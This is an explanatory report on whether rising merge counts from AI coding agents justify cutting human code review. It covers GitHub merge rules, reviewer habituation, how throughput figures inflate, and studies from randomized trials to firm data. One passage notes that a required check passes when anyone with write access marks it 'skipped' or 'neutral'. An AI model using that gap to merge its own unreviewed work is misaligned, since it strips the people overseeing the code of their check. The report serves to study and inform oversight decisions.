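# Productivity metrics as a reason to reduce human oversight of AI coding agents

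## How an agent's code reaches users, and where people check it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, editing files and running tests, with or without a person present. Companies usually judge coding agents by throughput, meaning output per person per period, which they most often measure by counting the code changes a team has accepted into its product. Some companies have cited rising throughput as a reason to let agents' changes reach users with less human oversight. In this oversight, people approve an agent's actions, review its code before the team accepts it, and monitor the code after release. The loss from cutting one of these checks depends on what people catch there.

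### From task to release

Most teams work on a shared platform such as GitHub. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the route a change usually follows. Suppose customers of an online shop complain that delivery dates are off by a day. Someone writes up the complaint as an issue, a task in a shared tracker, and the team discusses what the software should do instead. A person can stop a mistake at this stage, before any code exists, by rejecting a task that nobody should carry out or rewording one so vague that an agent would solve a different problem.

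A developer or an agent then opens a branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect anyone else's work. They save each set of related edits as a commit, which the team can reverse later. Anyone who reads the edits at this stage can notice if the work is going wrong, for instance if the agent has changed how the shop stores every date when only the display needed fixing.

Once the work looks complete, its author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for checks and review before it joins the main code. Automated tests run on it and catch the faults that somebody thought to write a test for, so if no test covers a customer in another time zone, the faulty fix passes. A person who looks at the test results can also notice that a test never ran, which may not block the merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, which documents the platform's merge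 rules, a required check counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", and any person or program with write access can set that status unless an administrator has tied the check to one named app.

A human reviewer then reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves the pull request or asks for changes. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) roughly divides this work between AI and people. According to GitHub, AI reviewers did well at finding typos, unused arguments and familiar patterns of insecure code. GitHub left architectural trade-offs, teaching junior colleagues, and deciding whether to build the feature at all to people. The list describes the models of 2025, and GitHub sells its own AI reviewer, but the tasks left to people mostly concern what the team wants, which no test can determine.

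Merging a pull request accepts its changes into the main code. GitHub presents the merge button as the point where a person takes responsibility for a change, but its documentation shows that administrators choose whether to require approvals, how many, and from whom. They can set GitHub to cancel an approval when new commits arrive, which is a sensible precaution with an agent that keeps adding to its work. They can also have pull requests merge automatically once all conditions are met, and by default the rules do not apply to administrators. Two companies that both report that they "require review" can therefore have quite different rules.

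Finally, the team packages the main code into a release with a version number, and users receive it. People who monitor the running software can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but by then users have encountered them too. A fault that surfaces only after merge or release is called an escaped defect. The usual remedy is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged change. A revert can't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending emails that promised customers the wrong delivery day or exposing a password.

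### How much of the route a tool covers

AI coding tools differ in how many of these steps they take over. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made widely available in June 2022, suggests code as a developer types. The developer still puts the change together line by line and has at least seen all of it.

From early 2025, several tools became agents that work beside a developer. The developer describes a task, and the agent edits files, runs the code and tries again while the developer watches, approves its proposals and decides what to keep. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents, and call agents that work alone "async". GitHub launched an async agent in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests, and notifies the developer when a draft pull request is ready. If such an agent had fixed the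 shop's delivery dates, the reviewer would have been the first person to see the fix. The informal checking that people used to do while writing the code now happens during review or not at all.

The boundary has since become less clear, because Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can work in either manner, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. A company's figure for agent-written changes may therefore combine those a developer watched the agent write with those nobody watched.

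### How human checks shrink

The most direct way to reduce oversight is to review fewer changes, but public GitHub projects have recently been reviewing a larger share of agents' changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written ones. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent its task; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

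Reviews can also continue but become less thorough. A substantive review includes at least one written comment, unlike a silent approval. To explain why reviews become less thorough, Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help label 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss review, then built a theory of causes and effects from them. Practitioners repeatedly give two causes. Reviewers start to skim when they have more to read, and they become less careful because agents' code looks clean and idiomatic, even when its logic is wrong. The theory organizes these beliefs into testable claims, but the researchers did not measure the effects.

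Teams can also replace a person's review with automated review, meaning comments or a verdict from an AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers repositories that receive pull requests from both agents and people. Of the agent pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by AI systems, 34.3% by both AI systems and people, and 8.1% by people alone. For human-written pull requests, the share reviewed by people alone was 25.2%. People probably check more code than these figures show, because maintainers may read it without leaving a record. Members of the Claude Code team, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), give a reason for replacing human review. They regard "did a human read the code?" as an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. On their team, Claude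 has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look.

Auto-approval allows a pull request to merge without a human reviewer's consent. On GitHub, an administrator can set this up by requiring passing tests, requiring no approvals, and turning on automatic merging. Many of the policies that Agarwal and colleagues collected require human sign-off for changes to security or core data and leave routine changes to automated checks. Others send every change to a person and accept the delay. A team can also drop the requirement for human approval altogether. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* cites a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI about a project in which Codex writes and merges the code, and people check it afterwards, if at all. The essay objects that such reports come from teams with new codebases and nobody to train, or from vendors with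 a replacement to sell, and that teams with older products and junior staff risk more.

Oversight can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the result. Better agents might explain it, since the study did not measure code quality over time, and careful reviewers would also be expected to approve more and comment less if the code improved.

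This result is compatible with that of Agarwal and colleagues, although they see the two as opposite. One team measured whether a person looked at all, and the other measured how closely people looked once they did. In the same project, people can easily start looking more often but less closely.

### The argument for less review

The case for cutting review on the strength of output figures has three premises and a conclusion, and each calls for its own evidence.

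1. Output has risen. This needs throughput counted in the same way before and after the agents arrived, a comparison that shows what would have happened without them, and some sign that finished software increased along with accepted changes.
2. Human review now limits output. This needs records of where changes wait and for how long, and a reason to think that more software would reach users if the wait disappeared.
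3. No harm is visible. This needs counts of escaped defects, reverts, security flaws and rework (effort spent correcting recent work), over a period long enough for slow damage to appear and with enough data to reveal a rise if there was one.
4. Therefore the company can cut review. This needs a comparison of similar changes with and without review, because a clean record so far belongs to agents whose work people were still checking.

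Engineering leaders take the second premise seriously. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, that many of them are concerned about the growing load of code review. In *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026), Ankit Jain argues for dropping the practice because reviewers could not keep up even when people wrote all the code. He says pull requests waited for days and reviewers skimmed them. Jain, who runs a company that sells developer tools, cites data on 10,000 developers in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. The same teams completed only 21% more tasks, so merge counts may overstate the rise in output.

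Demirer and colleagues model the bottleneck with a simple formula. If an agent produces an amount *a* of work at some stage and a person has *h* hours to review it, the agent's usable output is min(*a*, *φh*), where *φ* is the amount of work a person can review in an hour. Once *a* exceeds *φh*, a faster agent adds no usable output, and output grows only if people review for longer or get through more per hour. The formula supports the complaint about review, but it assumes that unreviewed output is worth nothing. A company that drops review rejects that assumption, so it has to show how much unreviewed output is worth, which throughput figures don't measure.

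It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from reading code. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ‘26* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests from customers of its measurement software. At the 75th percentile, agent pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes for pull requests written without AI. The review itself took 382 minutes, compared with 252. Most of the difference is time spent waiting for a reviewer, which a team can reduce by changing how it assigns reviews, without removing the reviewer.

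Another objection to the bottleneck argument is that it rests on a wrong idea of what review is for. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) endorses David Poll's point that reviewers do catch bugs, but that review is mainly for deciding whether a change belongs in the product. Fowler also sees it as a way to keep the code healthy. Review also spreads knowledge through a team and gives somebody besides the author a sense of owning the code. If this is right, a company could cut review, see no increase in defects for a year, and still find later that few of its engineers understand the system well enough to repair it.

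### Merges and other measures of output

Throughput in these arguments nearly always means merged pull requests per engineer. This measure is attractive because the platform already records who opened each pull request and when it merged, so counting them takes almost no effort. A manager can compare this month with the same month two years ago, or compare the organisation with others. LinearB publishes a scale on which more than 2.0 merges per developer per week puts an organisation in the top tenth and fewer than 0.66 puts it in the bottom 40%.

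Researchers had tried to measure more than activity well before coding agents arrived. The DORA programme (DevOps Research and Assessment), which began its studies in 2014, measures how well a team delivers software to users. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Nathen Harvey defines its five measures. Three measure "throughput", which DORA uses in a broader sense than merges per engineer: the time from commit to running in production, the frequency of deployment (putting a new version into use), and the time needed to recover from a failed deployment. The other two measure instability: the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned work after an incident. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, dates the last measure to 2024, when the researchers wanted a direct measure of rework.

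DORA has repeatedly found that teams which deliver quickly also tend to deliver reliably. Someone might quote this in favour of lighter review, but a correlation across teams doesn't show whether a given team would stay reliable after removing a check, since good tests and small changes could produce both the speed and the reliability.

The SPACE framework covers more of the work itself. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) divides productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Pull requests count as activity, and the paper advises teams never to use activity measures alone, because activity can rise when tools improve or when people work longer hours to get around bad ones. It recommends measuring at least three of the five dimensions and including at least one survey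 measure. In its code review example, the number of reviews completed counts as activity, while the thoughtfulness of those reviews counts as collaboration. A dashboard can easily show the number of reviews rising while nobody records how thoughtful they are. Engineering Enablement's *Five years later* recounts the first time all six authors met in person, in 2026. They saw pull-request counts becoming popular again with AI, and one of them, Chandra Maddila, pointed out that a single developer with a group of agents can now produce an enormous number of pull requests.

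Counts become even less reliable when people's standing depends on them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern's (1997) essay on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Merged pull requests have become a target in at least one documented case. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set out to double them. Such a target can distort the count without anyone cheating, for example if an engineer splits one change into two or a busy reviewer approves a colleague's work a little sooner.

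Merges are a better measure than lines of code partly because, on many teams, a second person has to accept each change. If a company drops that requirement, its merge count will keep the same name but include changes that only automated checks have passed, and part of any later increase will come from the weaker review requirement.

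## Checking the throughput figure

In public projects, a merge often shows only that the person who wrote the code was satisfied with it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests by developers who use Claude Code. In 95% of cases, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. When a company reports that merges per engineer have risen by 50%, the figure's meaning depends on which merges it counted, how many people it divided them by, and what it compared the result with.

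### What the count includes

A count of opened pull requests includes work that the team later rejects. Counting only merged ones avoids this but misses recent work that is still waiting, so the latest weeks look less productive than they were. Researchers usually correct for this by giving every pull request the same number of days to merge; Hua allowed seven.

Line counts are also flawed because an agent can write more lines to do the same job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out a similar weakness in pull request counts, which developers can raise by splitting one task into several without doing more work in total.

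Many teams also have bots, accounts that open pull requests automatically, for example to update a library. Excluding b pull requests from the count is easy but may change it little. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all 33,228 merged pull requests in two open-source projects that make software for running language models. Bots contributed 0.17% of the growth in merges in one project and none in the other. A bot filter also leaves most agents' work in the count, because agents often work through a developer's own account. Hua excluded bot accounts and still collected thousands of pull requests that Claude Code had helped to write.

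Splitting a task into several pull requests can be legitimate, since small ones are easier to review. But this raises the count, so it helps to check the average size of a pull request and the number per task in the tracker. A stable average size is evidence against splitting but doesn't rule it out. If an agent writes twice as much code for the same task, the work can be split into two pull requests that are each as large as the single one was before.

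Agents also make it easy to do small jobs, such as correcting documentation or tidying a settings file. These may be useful, but a hundred of them are worth less than a hundred ordinary changes. Fixes to earlier merges are more misleading. A team that merges a faulty change, reverts it, tries again and then patches the second attempt has four merges for one working feature, while a team that gets the feature right the first time has one.

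People may also be working longer. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. At a given level of AI use, each additional hour of coding in a week was associated with about 2.2% more pull requests. On that estimate, five extra hours a week would be associated with about 11% more pull requests, with no change in AI use.

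### A worked example

Suppose a team of 40 engineers merged 200 pull requests in March last year and 300 in March this year, and the company reports a 50% gain. Someone then checks the merges and finds that engineers split 40 tasks into two pull requests each, where they would previously have opened one. This accounts for 40 of the extra merges. The team also merged 20 more reverts and fixes to recent work than in March last year.

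The corrected count is 300 − 40 − 20 = 240, and 240 / 200 = 1.2, so the gain is 20%.

Even this figure may be too high. Suppose 10 of the 20 were reverts of changes that nobody tried again. The 10 merges they undid are still in the count, and removing them leaves 230, a gain of 15%. An engineer can make such corrections without reading every pull request by labeling a random sample from both months, preferably without knowing which month each pull request came from, and estimating the shares from that.

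Another approach is to estimate the work in each pull request instead of counting them all equally. Epoch AI, a research institute, had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each merged change in OpenAI's public Codex repository. It excluded bots, code imported from elsewhere, and code restored after a revert. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output estimated at more than 24 hours of unassisted work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

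For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the method is more reliable for tracking trends than for estimating hours. Epoch AI also treats the result as only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### How many people the figure covers

Total merges are a poor measure of individual output if the number of people has changed. In the two open-source projects, the number of contributors rose over the same period as merges. If the invented team had grown from 40 engineers to 44, its corrected output would have risen from 5 merges per engineer to about 5.5, a gain of 9% rather than 20%.

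Whom the company counts matters just as much. If it divides last year's 200 merges by all 40 engineers, but this year's 240 by the 30 who merged anything, it will report a rise from 5 to 8 merges per engineer, or 60%. Output per engineer will also rise, even if no engineer does anything differently, if the company starts counting merges by people outside engineering but still divides by the number of engineers. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied companies that use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. About a quarter of the agent's users in his data were not software engineers, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

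Researchers often restrict their samples to active engineers, for good statistical reasons. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers' use of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a text terminal. Their estimates cover only people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. A company can't apply their result to its whole headcount, which includes people who rarely merge anything.

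### What the figure is compared with

The easiest comparison is with the same company a month or a year earlier, but holidays, hiring and release schedules also change output. Hua compared developers who switched to a newer Claude model with developers who kept using another one. Both groups opened fewer pull requests in the week after a model release, so a before-and-after comparison would have made better models appear to reduce output. Relative to those who didn't switch, the switchers merged 2.4% more pull requests, with a 95% interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The study compared one model with a slightly older one over a single week, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI.

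DX's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* gives a preliminary estimate from a before-and-after comparison. DX is a vendor of software for measuring engineering teams. In a random sample drawn from 400 companies, AI use rose by 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, while merged pull requests rose by 9.97%. DX excluded teams that set pull-request targets for individual engineers, which removes an obvious reason for inflation. But it had no comparison group of non-users and did not report the size of the pull requests. The companies were also already using AI at the start, so the 10% reflects increased AI use and anything else that changed in those fifteen months.

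A comparison with non-users can remove some of these influences. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If a similar team without agents had gone from 200 merges to 220, counted in the same way, that 10% rise would leave only 10 of the invented team's 20 percentage points that could be attributed to the agents.

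Sarkar used this method for Cursor's agent. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published on Cursor's own website, reports that merges rose 39% after the agent became the default, relative to the trend at companies that did not use Cursor. The average lines and files per merge did not change significantly, so it is less likely that the increase came from splitting work into smaller merges. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) described the result as companies with the agent merging 39% more than companies without it. That compares the number of merges rather than the change in merges, and two groups' numbers can differ by 39% before either has an agent.

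The study covers about 1,000 companies, but the 39% comes from 24 that used Cursor and 8 that didn't. With so few non-users, a reorganization or hiring freeze at one or two of them could noticeably change the result. Sarkar found no significant change in the revert rate over the following six months, which is encouraging, but a sample of 32 companies could be too small to detect a moderate increase. Even if the revert rate stays constant, a team with 39% more merges has 39% more reverts.

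Any comparison with non-users can suffer from selection bias, which arises when the people or changes compared already differed beforehand. To limit this bias, Murphy-Hill and colleagues used non-adopters' daily output to project what adopters would have merged without the new tools. Adopters merged 24% more than projected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, so the groups had not already begun to diverge. An event that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch that spring, could still have raised the estimate.

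The estimated effect of adopting AI can depend heavily on which developers the adopters are compared with. At the company that aimed to double merges, He and colleagues estimated that developers' own monthly output had grown 1.46-fold, but the estimated effect of adoption shrank when they compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI.

### Comparing engineers with themselves

Heilman and colleagues avoided comparing different people at all. They asked whether the same engineer completed more pull requests in weeks of heavier Copilot use. A simplified version of their model is:

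ln E[*PRs*] = engineer + week + *β*₁(coding hours) + *β*₂(browser hours) + *γ*(level of Copilot use)

The engineer term controls for anything constant about a person, such as skill, and the week term controls for anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. The two measures of hours control for how much the person worked. For the heaviest level of use, *γ* was 0.340, which corresponds to 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without Copilot (e^0.340 − 1 = 0.405). Light use was associated with 21% more and moderate use with 39% more.

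The 40.5% applies to the weeks of heaviest Copilot use, which were 22.4% of the total. Engineers did not use Copilot at all in 32.5% of weeks. Weighting each level of use by how common it was gives an average roughly 23% higher than if no one had used Copilot in any week, assuming Copilot caused the whole difference. A company that quotes "40% more" as its overall gain therefore overstates it. There is a similar gap in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data, where engineers merged 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use than in weeks with none, about twice the average gain of 24%.

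Heilman and colleagues also tested several of the ways in which a count can mislead:

- If engineers were splitting their work, the increase should have been largest for small pull requests. In the heaviest weeks it was 70% for those that touched seven or more files.
- If they were doing more trivial work, leaving out changes to settings and documentation should have reduced the gain. It rose to 58%.
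- If the whole team had been busy, an engineer's Copilot use should also have predicted teammates' output. The association there was only 1–2%.
- If engineers had written more by reviewing less, their reviews of other people's code should have fallen. They rose.

These checks are better than most companies will manage, and they make splitting an unlikely explanation for the result. However, engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when the work suits it, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. Even a change to seven source files can be easy. Both Microsoft teams were studying products that their employer sells or owns, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues state that this may have influenced their choices.

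### What randomized trials found

Assigning AI at random removes the problem of people choosing when to use it. An early set of field experiments did this with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports a combined increase of 26% in completed tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

Becker and colleagues at the research organization METR measured time instead. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided which tasks the developers could use AI for. Because the tasks were listed before the assignment, nobody could make AI look better by dividing them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

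The trial ran from February to June 2025, mainly with Cursor and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it measured reflects older tools. The gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured still matters for any company that supports its merge count with a staff survey. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added, possibly because they had the earlier result in mind.

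METR tried to repeat the trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The raw results leaned towards a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In a February 2026 update, however, METR (2026) called this an unreliable signal, for reasons that would affect almost anyone attempting such a trial now:

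- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.
- Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.
- Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

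METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raises the overall estimate from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. The missing developers and tasks could therefore matter more than anything the trial measured.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Tools and period | Compared with | Result |
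|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor, February–June 2025 | Tasks randomly assigned to no AI | 19% more time per task |
| Schulz, on Sarkar's study | Cursor's agent, released November 2024 | Companies without Cursor | 39% more merges |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in the code editor, February–December 2025 | Same engineer's weeks without Copilot | 40.5% more pull requests in the heaviest weeks |
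| DX (vendor) | AI tools in general, November 2024–February 2026 | Same companies earlier | 10% more merges |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, January–April 2026 | Projection from non-adopters | 24% more merges |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. A developer who runs three agents at once may spend longer on each task and still merge more in a week, so a slowdown per task and a rise in merges can happen together.

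Newer tools also do more of the work. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits rose 40% with autocomplete and 180% once autonomous agents were added. But studies of newer tools don't always give higher estimates. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared terminal agents with what engineers could already do using Copilot in their editors, so their baseline already included any benefit from Copilot.

The length of the study matters because people take time to change what they use AI for. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a second study by Sarkar, of 500 companies that use Cursor. After better models arrived, developers first did more work of the same difficulty and only moved on to harder tasks after four to six weeks. A company that measures the first month may see a jump in merges that later levels off as each merge contains harder work. A gain can also disappear.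 Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no clear decline over four months, but they note that in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an early rise had gone by the third month.

The age of the code probably explains part of the slowdown METR measured. The projects in its first trial averaged 1.1 million lines, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years, so they already knew much of what an agent would have had to work out. But the new recruits in the second trial included people from smaller and newer projects, and their estimated speedup was smaller than the original developers'. The confidence intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from this difference, but it doesn't support the idea that AI helps more simply because the code is newer.

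Published comparisons give some support for average gains of roughly 10% to 40% in merged pull requests. Those comparisons end by April 2026, so a team with newer tools could have gained more. A company that reports a doubling should still be able to produce the corrected count, the number of engineers in both periods, and the change at a comparable team without agents.

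## Whether more merged code means more finished software

Even a carefully corrected rise in merges can leave users with little new software. A merged change may wait months for a release, or belong to a feature that the team later abandons. Researchers have tracked the extra code closer to release in public GitHub projects and at several hundred companies, and in both settings finished work rose much less than code did.

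### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output at six points between a line of code and a release. Their study (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35275) combines public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who never did, using the non-adopter's figures from exactly one year earlier. Because people often try a new tool when they are already busy, the non-adopter also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

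The one-year gap reduces the problem of apparent non-users who use AI privately, but any general change in how people used GitHub between the two years can be mistaken for an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on different machines. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. So some of AI's apparent effect may come from who adopts tools and when, though that could hardly explain a doubling of commits.

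| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working beside a developer | Agents working alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The combined column, which adds the other three and rounds the result, gives the study's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These figures are not quite comparable. A "project" is any repository the developer contributed to that week, finished or not, and the releases figure excludes agents that work alone because the researchers could not isolate those agents' contribution. The figures for agents that work beside a developer are safer to compare, and there commits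 rose 109% and releases 20%. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports increases of 240% for commits, 80% for projects and again 30% for releases in a larger sample of more than 500,000 developers.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software too. A project that publishes once a month will show no increase even if each release contains twice as many features. The estimate also covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, or 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis.

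Any of these percentages may not apply to a particular company's staff, because they are averages across people. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. When working alongside agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Full-time engineers probably resemble the most active quarter.

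The researchers had no direct measure of quality and could not see private repositories or software that companies build for internal use, but they looked for signs that people were using the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

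Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. They can't tell whether the cause is poor apps or people's limited attention. The number of successful apps can still rise as the share that fail grows. If 14% of 100,000 apps a month get more than ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 when 21% of 50,000 did. So there may be somewhat more apps with a modest audience, even though total use is flat.

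### Why extra code can add so little

To explain the pattern, the researchers model each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort spent on it. In simplified notation:

*Y* = [*aX*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*H*^*r*]^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

*Y* is the stage's output, *X* is the code that arrives, and *H* is the human effort of reviewing, testing, designing and coordinating. The weight *a* sets how much output depends on code rather than effort. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If *s* is well above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of effort. If *s* is close to 0, the stage needs the two in almost fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

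The researchers estimated *s* at 0.25, which makes *r* equal to −3. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that *X*, *H* and *Y* all start at 1. An agent then produces ten times as much code while human effort stays the same:

*Y* = [0.5 × 10^−3 + 0.5 × 1^−3]^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Ten times the code gives 26% more output. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26 times the original, so a tenfold increase in code already provides nearly all the possible gain.

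The weight that best fitted the data was 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to about 1.59. But code must pass through five such stages before release, and each one reduces the gain. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if nobody put more effort into the later stages. The measured effect of autocomplete, which only helps people write code, was 10%. Agents exceeded the formula's maximum for a tool that only writes code. The researchers attribute this to agents also helping with later work, such as assembling the pull request, and they expect the bottleneck to move to later stages as agents improve.

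The same arithmetic shows why people want to relieve the bottleneck. If human effort doubles after code has grown tenfold, output rises from 1.26 to about 2.5. Output also rises with anything that lets an hour of human effort go further, such as changes that take less time to check. But if a company cuts review to save scarce effort and puts nothing in its place, *H* falls, and under this formula output approaches zero as *H* does. The formula does, however, treat unreviewed code as worthless, as does the researchers' simpler formula for review time.

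The model also fits reality only loosely. The researchers chose two numbers to match five measured effects, all from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and they describe the results as suggestive. *H* covers every kind of human work after the code exists, so an elasticity of 0.25 doesn't show whether a team is short of review or of something else, such as product decisions.

### What happened inside companies

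Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied review directly. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to track their engineering teams. The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without the tools. The researchers consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firms are growing.

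The researchers measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a widely used task tracker. Teams normally close an issue once its code is running in production. The researchers also counted epics, Jira's term for whole features or projects. Both measures are closer than merges to what users receive.

The paper has changed as new data arrived. The version of 4 August 2026 covers data up to March, and the latest, dated 14 November, covers data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the latest version's results.

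| After a firm adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Their November estimate is above 12%, so it is out of date to cite the paper as showing no gain. The newer data include five more months of better agents and a different set of firms, and either could explain the higher estimate. Even so, finished work rose by well under half as much as pull requests did.

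Larger issues do not seem to explain why engineers closed the same number of them. For the August version, the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. Other explanations remain. In its summary of an early version, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or repairing old code, and that cautious firms may use AI for minor maintenance. The number of issues that product managers write can also limit how many a team resolves. None of these explanations would by itself make reviews take longer.

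### A queue or worse drafts

Longer reviews could mean that reviewers have too much to read. In that case, good work is waiting in a queue, and a company could release it sooner by adding reviewers or by skipping reviews that rarely find anything. Longer reviews could also mean that agents' drafts are worse and reviewers are spending the extra time finding and repairing faults. In that case, skipping review would pass the faults on to users.

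There is clear evidence that pull requests are queuing for review. In the November version, they waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start. One junior engineer the researchers interviewed had only one senior colleague who could approve changes, and that colleague looked at them about once a week. At the company that aimed to double merges, He and colleagues found that the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Firms can't easily fix this by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

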